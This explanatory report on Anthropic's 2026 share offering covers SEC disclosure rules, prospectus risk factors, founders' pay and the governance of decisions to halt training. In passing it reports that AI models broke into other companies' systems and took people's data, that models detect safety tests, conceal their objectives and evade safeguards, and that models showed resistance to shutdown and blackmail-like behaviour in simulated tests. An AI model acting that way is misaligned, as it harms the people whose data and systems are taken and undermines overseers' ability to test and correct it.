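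As of May, the SEC had no disclosure rules specifically on AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). It applies its general rules, and has been particularly concerned with "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do or how much they use it. SEC staff had also begun to question companies' statements about AI when reviewing filings, according to Donohue, a securities lawyer. Neither effort targets companies that disclose too little about how their models misbehave.

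On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. The committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report on important uses of it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rebuffed the idea the same day. He said that companies already had to report such matters if they were material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). The proposal was mostly about how ordinary companies use AI, and wouldn't clearly have required a developer to report accidents during testing even if Atkins had accepted it.

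Atkins has since pushed for less disclosure. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), he recalled in a speech on 17 February 2026 that regulators in 2005 had expected risk factors in annual reports to run two or three pages. He also suggested a new safe harbor for companies that don't discuss widely publicised events likely to affect most businesses, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. That might let a company leave out the general dangers of AI, but it shouldn't excuse Anthropic from describing what its own models did.

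Companies and investors disagree about such protections. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reported that companies blamed opportunistic lawsuits for longer risk sections, while investors wanted to keep disclosure strong. Governance Intelligence's *SEC's proposed Regulation S-K reform ignores growing material risks* reported that the shareholder group As You Sow opposed letting companies define for themselves what is material.

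An SEC proposal from May could affect Anthropic more directly. It would let large newly listed companies avoid some of the fuller disclosure requirements for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026).

### Is securities law a good way to learn about AI safety?

The training delay is the best argument that securities law helps inform the public about AI companies. Anthropic publishes far more about its models' failures than the law requires, yet the public seems to have learned of the delay only because the company was selling shares. Liability also gives outsiders a reason to question the company's account. Underwriters can defend themselves against a Section 11 claim only if they investigated as carefully as a prudent person would in managing their own property. Bankers aren't experts on model behaviour, but they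 can ask who reads the transcripts and what happens when a test breaks.

The main objection is that the law protects only people who buy shares. The people whose data Opus 4.7 took, for example, could recover nothing under Section 11. A prospectus has to disclose harm to anyone else only if that harm is likely to affect the company's value. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to the public.

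Length is also a problem. Mowshowitz complained that such filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate, and a reader looking for safety information has to pick it out from ordinary warnings about competition and taxes. This is close to the "avalanche of trivial information" that the Supreme Court worried about in 1976.

Listing could make Anthropic less open. In September it corrected parts of its July account of the incidents. If a listed company published such a correction and its shares fell, investors might sue over the original statement. They would have to prove intent or recklessness under Rule 10b-5, so an honest mistake shouldn't lead to liability. But defending a lawsuit is expensive, so company lawyers may prefer a short, cautious statement to an early account that might turn out to be wrong.

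A safety law can require developers to report incidents whether or not they matter to investors, but it still needs a threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model used it to get around its developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. None of the four break-ins clearly meets either test.

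## How does the filing describe AI safety as a risk to investors?

Anthropic told investors that they could lose money if its safety work failed, and that the work itself was expensive and might hold the company back. The risk factors begin on page 26 of Anthropic's S-1 and take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They include everyday problems, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power, and the possibility that AI could threaten humanity.

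In most of the safety warnings, Anthropic names something that might go wrong, then says how it would hurt the business. For example, it warns that its models might improve too quickly for its safety work to keep up, making accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation more likely, as Ortutay reported.

The table sorts the warnings by how an event would cause a loss. The wording comes from press reports that quoted the prospectus, including one by ABC News and Chakravorti and Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). One quotation is from *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times about the September draft, so Anthropic may have changed that wording before October.

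| How investors could lose | Anthropic's wording | Past event or possibility? | Quoted by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An accident drives customers away | "broad reputational damage" | The break-ins happened; losing customers is a possibility | Ortutay |
| Precautions slow the company down | "resource-intensive" | A present cost; falling behind is a possibility | The Straits Times |
| New regulation limits growth | "sweeping regulatory responses" | Possibility | Ortutay |
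| Its public positions cause a political backlash | "significant reputational harm" | The dispute is under way; further harm is a possibility | Nolan |
| Someone sues over harm by a model | "may be used against us in litigation" | Possibility | Chakravorti |
| Advanced AI causes a catastrophe | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Possibility | ABC News |

### Losing customers after an accident

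Anthropic attracts business customers partly by stressing safety, so an accident would damage one of its main selling points. Losing even a few customers could be serious because, as Ortutay reported, a large part of its revenue comes from a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and a few distribution channels. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, but some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Missing certain obligations could also put the company in default on other agreements.

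At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $67 billion a year. If it lost a tenth of that, or $6.7 billion a year, it would still owe much of its computing bill.

The four break-ins were accidents of this kind, but customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July, and Mowshowitz calculated that its revenue from July to September was 45% higher than in the previous three months. He thought this was poor growth by Anthropic's standards, but blamed unpopular models and stronger competition rather than the break-ins. Two months is a short time for a large company to replace a supplier, so renewals by the biggest customers over the next year would be better evidence.

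Mills and Radar Digital both used the break-in with the stored password as their example and listed nearly the same actions, probably because Anthropic used it as the example in the prospectus. If so, investors read most about the incident that Anthropic considered least worrying.

Anthropic also warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could turn the public against the whole industry. Investors therefore can't judge this risk from Anthropic's precautions alone, because a careless competitor could cause such an incident.

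### A selling point and a cost

In the September draft, Anthropic called building reliable and secure AI a "collective responsibility" and said it believed that "the market will reward it". But it also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. New models drive its revenue, so it considered a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases part of staying at the frontier.

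These statements are consistent, since a company can believe that an investment will pay off without being able to prove it. But customers can reward safety only if they can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. If a competitor's accident makes them distrust every developer, Anthropic will have paid for precautions without getting the commercial benefit. The events of summer 2026 don't show which outcome is more likely, because Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins only nine days after OpenAI disclosed its attack on Hugging Face.

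In the public filing, Anthropic similarly admitted that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills expected shareholder pressure to worsen this conflict.

Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, published before the filing, told investors to look in the S-1 for safety incidents and for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models. The filing included an example of each, the break-ins and the delayed training run. The September draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

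The nearest substitute is a figure Anthropic published in September. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research. Doubling that share would leave the rest of the research with about 6% less computing power, which seems manageable. But one week may not be typical, and the figure leaves out salaries and the revenue lost when the company delays a model. An investor could ask Anthropic to report the share every quarter, which would show whether safety work keeps up as the company grows.

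### Regulation and politics

In the passages reporters quoted, Anthropic mostly described regulation as something governments might impose after an accident. The company has also asked for some regulation. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, before the public filing, and proposed a specific law on 30 November.

A rule that binds every developer delays everyone's revenue but leaves Anthropic about as far ahead or behind as it was, at least among the companies the law covers. A precaution that Anthropic takes alone exposes investors to a further risk, because it gives competitors time to catch up. That risk may explain why, in Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the only precaution Anthropic would take alone was to accept outside evaluators.

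Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors without it. An investor who agrees should see the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law as a limit on the main plan in the prospectus, though the wait would also apply to Anthropic's American competitors.

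The political risk is easier to assess because much of it has already happened. Anthropic refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic was sending technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control.

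Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A district court largely sided with it in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned that the dispute might damage its reputation however the case ends. According to Nolan, it also said that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra contract protections.

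This dispute complicates the idea that safety helps Anthropic win customers. Its limits on military use may reassure some businesses, but Anthropic lost much of its work for one very large customer because of them.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Anthropic warned that its own public statements about the dangers of AI could become evidence against it. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A company that has published detailed warnings about its models will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

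The prospectus adds to that evidence. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also admitted that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Both statements describe things that have already happened, but Anthropic did not say in the quoted passages that anyone had built such a weapon with its help, so that harm remains a possibility.

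Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The company would then have to pay out of its own funds, which it also needs for computing. Shareholders can't normally lose more than they invested, so victims would bear any damage beyond what Anthropic could pay. An investor could ask what Anthropic's insurance policies cover, particularly when a model acts without instructions.

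### Catastrophic and existential risk

Anthropic's warning about humanity is cautious. The company wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others that advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. The warning gives no probability, but Nolan noted that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

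A warning about extinction is of almost no use to an investor, because selling Anthropic's shares wouldn't protect anyone and no other investment would pay out. A lesser catastrophe is more relevant to a financial decision, because it could lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost sales. It could also hurt other companies in an investor's portfolio, so someone who owns a broad index fund might reasonably want Anthropic to take more precautions than would maximise its own value.

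### What Anthropic may not know about its own models

Several of the most useful warnings concern Anthropic's ability to detect problems in its models. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that models may detect when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the public filing, it said models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

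Anthropic also relies on its models to do more of the checking. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that a flaw in one model could pass into the next, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models" in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic added that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its development until afterwards.

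Investors have reason to rely less on Anthropic's statement that it found no sign of the four models evading oversight, because the company warns in the same filing that its models are getting better at hiding what they do. The finding may still be correct, but the warning is also why they might want an outside investigation such as METR's.

Press reports also suggest that Anthropic made one warning more definite between the draft and the public filing. According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, the draft said that its models "could" show self-preserving behaviour, including attempts to resist shutdown and behaviour "resembling blackmail". Mills reported from the public filing that AI models, including Anthropic's own, had already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Anthropic had published such results from simulated tests in 2025. If both reports are accurate about the wording,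 the company replaced a possibility with a past event, as the court decisions on hypothetical warnings encourage companies to do. But both reports are paraphrases, and the draft may have mentioned the past cases elsewhere.

### Is the list unusual?

Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who studies share offerings, said that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported his view but also quoted an expert who said of AI, "This is not an ordinary technology risk".

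A chart in Mills's article compares the length of the risk sections in several technology companies' filings. Anthropic's has about 69,800 words, and the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400. People don't expect Quantinuum's products to end civilisation, so a company can have a very long risk section without posing an existential threat, which supports Ritter's argument. Meta's section had only 15,600 words, less than a quarter of Anthropic's total, but Meta went public in 2012.

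The other expert has a better case on the content. Makers of cars and drugs also warn about accidents, lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, but they don't usually warn that their product may recognise a safety test and behave differently during it, or that the damage could be too large for the world's insurers to cover. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the disclosures unusually exhaustive, and Mills wrote that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes.

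Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic had said too little. He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He is right about the passive voice, since Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", including by some people at the company, without saying whether the company agrees with them.

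But in a neighbouring passage Anthropic warned more directly, and in its own voice, of a risk that AI systems could act harmfully "independently and at scale without human intervention". The passages on weapons and insurance also make it hard to argue that the company hid the danger. Mowshowitz has a stronger case when he says that Anthropic treats alignment as an ordinary business problem. For instance, after warning that flaws could compound from one model to the next, the company told investors that its ability to deploy useful models could suffer.

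The text partly supports him on the cost of safety. Anthropic called the work expensive but didn't say in the draft how much it spent. It did disclose that it had delayed a frontier model by more than a month for security. It also told investors on the cover of the prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic probably wouldn't have put that on the first page if it were trying to hide its willingness to give up profit, though it didn't say there how much it would give up.

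Anthropic had reason to exaggerate the risks, because a long list of warnings helps in court if something goes wrong. It also had reason to understate them, because a high estimate of the chance of disaster could put off investors. The filing therefore lists many dangers, but the passages that the press quoted give no probabilities.

Chakravorti also complained that the prospectus describes harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. That is mostly true of the risk factors, whose purpose is to warn investors. Page 186, outside that section, is a partial exception. According to Carpenter, Anthropic wrote there that AI could concentrate power and wealth and that misaligned systems "could corrupt institutional decision-making".

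Chakravorti also found specific gaps by comparing the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of people's abilities as they hand work to a machine. He argued that this could eventually matter to shareholders too, because AI looks more productive than it is when nobody counts the cost of checking its work. This criticism is more practical for an investor than the one about extinction, since customers who discover such costs may buy less.

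### How do SpaceX and OpenAI compare?

The closest comparison is the S-1 filed publicly on 20 May 2026 by SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main part of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%, according to the Reuters story, compared with 28% for Anthropic. SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites in those pages, which left much less room for the dangers of AI.

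Reuters and the Associated Press compared only the number of pages, not what the two companies said about harm by their models, and length is a poor measure of candour. Reuters also wrote that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction. It published this more than three months after SpaceX's listing, which suggests that SpaceX had given no warning as stark as Anthropic's. The page counts don't show whether SpaceX was equally open about particular failures of Grok.

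Anthropic told investors how many models were involved in the break-ins, what caused the open connection, and what one model did inside someone else's system. Its warnings about catastrophe are much vaguer, and an investor would struggle to say what evidence would show that the risk had risen or fallen.

OpenAI would be a better comparison than SpaceX, because its whole business is AI and its models also broke into another company's systems. It had submitted a draft by June (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*), but it later put off its offering and does not appear to have made a prospectus public. When it does, investors can compare how the two companies describe the incidents of July 2026.

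## What was Dario Amodei paid?

Anthropic put Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 at $17,958,298, of which $654,167 was salary. Almost three-quarters was the estimated value of stock and options, and much of the rest was spent on protecting him. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, checked the main figures against the prospectus. Subtracting the published items from the totals gives the amounts for awards and unexplained benefits.

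| Part of 2025 pay | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 | 3.6% |
| Stock and option awards | $13,293,490 | 74.0% |
| Personal security | $2,745,874 | 15.3% |
| Private flights | $97,055 | 0.5% |
| Unexplained benefits | $1,167,712 | 6.5% |
| Total | $17,958,298 | |

The last three items make up the $4,010,641 that Anthropic listed as "other compensation". Press reports did not explain the remaining $1.17 million. SEC rules require companies to identify benefits of that size, so the prospectus probably identifies them in a footnote.

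Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, received $16.4 million in total, including the same salary and awards as he did. Subtracting those and the $1,293,629 that Anthropic spent on her protection and transport leaves roughly $1.1 million to $1.2 million unexplained. The unexplained money in his total therefore probably paid for something both siblings received on equal terms, rather than something specific to the chief executive's job.

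### The security bill

Anthropic's board decided in 2025 that the Amodeis and their families needed more protection, citing security studies and growing media attention. The company paid for bodyguards, home surveillance, and private cars with drivers, according to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). Dario Amodei's security programme also requires him to use private jets. The SEC counts such spending as pay because the executive benefits personally, even when the company has a good business reason for it.

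Two incidents in 2026 suggest that the board was right to worry. In April a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". In August a Claude user claimed in a chat to have bought a rifle and to have Amodei in his sights. Anthropic reported him to the police, and he later said he had been joking.

Meta spent $25.1 million on security and flights for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2025, almost nine times what Anthropic spent on Amodei's. Excluding security and flights, Amodei's total pay was $15.1 million.

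### How much were the stock awards worth?

Anthropic pays its executives in two kinds of stock award. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share later if certain conditions are met, such as still working at the company. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually its value on the day of the grant, so it pays off only if the share price rises.

Companies report both at their estimated value on the day they grant them and don't change the figure later. If the shares rise quickly, the reported pay soon looks far too low. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, estimated that Amodei's 2025 awards would be worth about $330 million if the market valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. The offering price was lower, so her figure needs scaling down:

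- $2 trillion divided by about 16.9 billion shares is about $118 a share.
- $330 million multiplied by 83 and divided by 118 is about $230 million.
- $230 million is about 17 times the $13.3 million that Anthropic reported.

Both figures are valid. The smaller one is the value of the award to Amodei when the board made it, and the larger one includes the rise in the share price since then. Neither is money he received in 2025.

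### What changed in 2026

Anthropic doubled Dario and Daniela Amodei's annual salaries to $1.4 million each in July, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story based on the draft prospectus. Gerut reported that each sibling also received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units in February, and another 537,000 units in July. She valued each sibling's awards at $505 million if Anthropic is valued at $2 trillion. At $83 a share, the same awards would be worth about $350 million.

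The units become shares only if Anthropic goes public, which it has now done, and the Amodeis stay at the company while the shares arrive in quarterly instalments over several years. The awards will count towards their reported pay for 2026, which Anthropic should publish in the spring of 2027.

### Equal pay for seven founders

"Each co-founder is paid equal compensation," Anthropic wrote in the prospectus. The prospectus lists pay only for the Amodeis, because Anthropic doesn't count the other five co-founders (Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah) as executive officers. But each of the seven held 2,185,400 options they could use immediately and 639,500 units that would soon pay out, so the policy seems to apply in practice.

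Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed, called this unusual. Founders' pay normally diverges as their jobs do. In 2025 Dario Amodei's total pay was a little over $1.5 million higher than his sister's, and almost all of the difference was the cost of his security and flights.

The policy doesn't extend to other executives. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received $720,250 in 2025. That figure excludes the options to buy 1.4 million shares he received when he joined in 2024, because companies report an award only in the year they grant it. Comparing his 2025 pay with Amodei's therefore greatly overstates the difference between them.

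### How does Amodei compare with other chief executives?

Reuters ranked Amodei's pay in the middle of that at large technology companies, where totals vary widely. The last column shows "compensation actually paid", a second measure that the SEC requires listed companies to report. Among other things, it includes the year's change in the value of stock the executive has not yet earned.

| Chief executive | Reported pay, 2025 | "Actually paid" |
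| --- | --- | --- |
| Clayton Magouyrk, Oracle (joint) | $627.5 million | Not given |
| S&P 500 average | $22.8 million | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $18.0 million | Not given |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | $10.9 million | $213.9 million |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | $2.1 million | $13.2 million |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | $54,080 | Not given |

The average comes from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, and leaves out Musk's $158 billion stock plan at Tesla. Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, told Reuters that Amodei's total seemed low for a company worth $2 trillion.

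The ranking means little, as Musk's case shows. SpaceX reported the lowest pay in the table for him, then promised him 1.3 billion restricted shares in the months before its June 2026 listing. According to Gerut, he could eventually receive $650 billion to $700 billion if SpaceX reaches certain market values and meets other goals. One of the two awards requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space.

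### The founders' shares

Amodei's wealth depends almost entirely on shares he already owns. On 30 September each co-founder held between 231.8 million and 244.2 million shares, including options and units that were about to pay out, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, those stakes were worth $19.2 billion to $20.3 billion each, before the cost of exercising the options. Amodei's 240.6 million shares were the second-smallest stake.

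Each founder then sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, thought this looked bad because the share price fell soon afterwards, though he acknowledged that outsiders could not know their motives. The timing is less suspicious than his headline suggests because, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) explains, the founders sold to the banks at the offering price in a sale that Anthropic had announced in advance. Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his shares.

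Amodei still has about 237 million shares, so a one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of his stake by about $237 million, which is 13 times his reported pay for 2025. A one-cent rise adds about $2.4 million, more than his new salary of $1.4 million. Between the first public trade at $111.50 on 19 November and the close at $81.91 on 24 November, his stake lost about $7 billion on paper.

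### The pledge to give away 80%

All seven founders have promised to give 80% of their personal stakes to charity. Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who grow rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the pledge in the prospectus but called it a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

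At $83 a share, the pledge comes to about $112 billion for all seven, including about $16 billion for Amodei. He would keep about $4 billion. He could legally change his mind, but breaking such a public promise would do considerable damage to his reputation.

It is unclear whether he has begun giving away his shares. The prospectus lists another 4.6 million shares that he can vote but doesn't own. They are in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose donors recommend grants, often years after donating. Lichtenberg wrote that Amodei "no longer owns" these shares, implying that he gave them away. But Dina wrote that he votes shares held in two charity funds and that other people donate them. These appear to be the same shares.

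Anthropic has a separate Public Benefit Fund, to which it contributed 846.8 million of its own shares. These don't count towards the founders' pledge.

### What does the pay reward?

Amodei's awards reward him for staying at Anthropic and for a rising share price, and until November they also rewarded him for taking the company public. Neither Reuters nor Gerut mentioned a safety condition, such as passing an outside audit or avoiding incidents like the four break-ins. The 2025 and 2026 awards probably had none, because a company that stresses safety as much as Anthropic does would have had good reason to publicise one.

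SpaceX's awards to Musk show that a board can make stock awards depend on something other than profit. But a safety target is hard to choose. If Anthropic had cut Amodei's pay for every reported incident, he would have had a reason not to order the wider search through old transcripts, or not to publish its findings. A condition based on an outside evaluator's judgment would be harder to manipulate, if the company couldn't choose or dismiss the evaluator.

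### Do large shareholdings discourage delay?

A founder with $20 billion in shares may avoid anything that lowers their price, including a delay for safety. The strength of this incentive depends on the kind of delay. If a six-week delay cost Anthropic $1.5 billion in revenue and nothing else, the loss would be 0.1% of a $1.5 trillion company, and Amodei's stake would fall by about $20 million. That is more than he was paid in 2025, but it would hardly affect someone with his wealth.

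A delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would cost Amodei much more. If it cut the company's value by a tenth, he would lose about $2 billion. His shares therefore give him little reason to resist a short delay, but a strong reason to resist a long one that Anthropic undertakes alone. A law that slowed every developer equally would cost him less, and he has asked for one. He could also have proposed it because he sincerely believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing, so the proposal is weak evidence of his motives.

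Large holdings can also encourage caution. Agreements signed before the offering bar the founders from selling most of their remaining shares for up to a year, so they would share in the losses from a serious accident. An accident that wiped out a quarter of Anthropic's value would cost Amodei about $4.9 billion. But he can't lose more than his stake, so his shares give him no additional reason to prevent the much larger losses to everyone else.

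More money may matter less to someone who is already so rich. Yu told Reuters that founders can live off the stock they own without worrying about their pay in any particular year. Each founder also received $280 million in cash, so they would remain rich even if the company failed. On this view, the sale that Tangermann criticised made it easier for them to accept a costly delay.

The giving pledge would reduce Amodei's personal interest in the share price by four-fifths if he carried it out, but he might still care about the value of what he planned to give away. Many of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Supporters of this movement try to give where the measurable benefit is greatest, and favour causes such as global health and AI safety. Someone who expects to spend $16 billion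 on saving lives could feel a stronger duty to protect that money than someone who planned to spend it on themselves. A founder could also defend releasing a model early by arguing that the profits would pay for safety research.

Giving the shares away early would remove more of the conflict, especially if the charities then sold them. The founders would keep control, because their votes depend mainly on a special share that pays nothing.

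The same pressures affect the staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was worried about money displacing its mission, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described tension between effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls" at the company. An employee with a few million dollars in shares and a mortgage may care more about a 10% fall in the share price than a founder with $20 billion would. About half of the staff take part in a share donation programme, in which Anthropic matches each pledged share with up to three of its own. Many employees can't sell most of their stock until the spring of 2027, so they will still have a lot at stake when Anthropic decides in January whether to extend the delay.

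## Who at Anthropic can decide to stop training?

Anthropic's managers can stop a training run, and its board of directors can overrule them. Public shareholders cannot order or prevent a halt, because the seven co-founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote and an independent trust elects most of the board. Investors who dislike a costly delay can only complain, sue or sell their shares.

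There is some doubt about who makes the final decision inside Anthropic. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a University of Texas law programme on AI, had seen no explicit requirement that managers leave the release of a dangerous model to the board. The same question applies to stopping a training run. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board directs a company's business and normally appoints its chief executive, so managers decide unless the board steps in.

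### The duty to balance three interests

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Directors of an ordinary company can also accept a short-term loss, but they usually have to justify it as good for shareholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors can defend a halt in training by pointing to its benefits for everyone else, even if shareholders never recover the money. The law doesn't specify how much weight they should give each interest.

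Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Delaware law requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily own that many, but most small investors would have to join with others. A person whose data a Claude model had taken could not sue under this duty, though other laws might help.

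A shareholder who did sue would probably lose. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. This protects a board whether it stops training for three months or continues after looking at the same evidence.

### What each class of share decides

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Two of them carry a claim on profits, and the other three exist only to distribute power.

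| Class | Who holds it | What its votes decide | Claim on profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors, at one vote a share | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Generally, who fills four of the seven board seats | No |
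| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Some very large owners hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the offering, before the banks bought their extra shares. Either could meet the threshold for a lawsuit, but neither can use those shares to vote for a director.

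The co-founders had an obvious reason to want Class F. Their nearly equal stakes are each modest, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out, and all seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. The single Class F share still gives them a majority of the votes, and issuing more Class A stock can't dilute that majority.

A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote that share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders still at the company.

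### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust to hold directors to their public purpose when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust is set up so that trustees have no financial interest in the business. The trust's power grew in stages. The original plan was for it to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

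The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the offering. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

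The trustees must give the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits, advance notice of new trustee appointments. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies controlled by one person or group, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that Anthropic had used the exemption to appoint Amodei, a co-founder. The notice gives her an early chance to object to the people who will choose most of the board, though not a veto.

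Outsiders knew little about the trust's rules until the public filing. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described a trust that could block important company decisions under undisclosed terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic then published the trust agreement and the co-founders' agreement among 33 exhibits to the S-1.

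### If management wants a halt and public shareholders object

Suppose Amodei stops training for three months and most public shareholders want him to restart it. The company's actual delays suggest that he already has the power to stop, so the shareholders would have to find a way to reverse his decision.

Shareholders could propose a resolution telling the company to resume training. If at least four co-founders supported the halt, the co-founders' Class F shares would defeat the resolution, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote. Even if the resolution passed, it would probably be only a request, since Delaware law gives the board authority to run the business.

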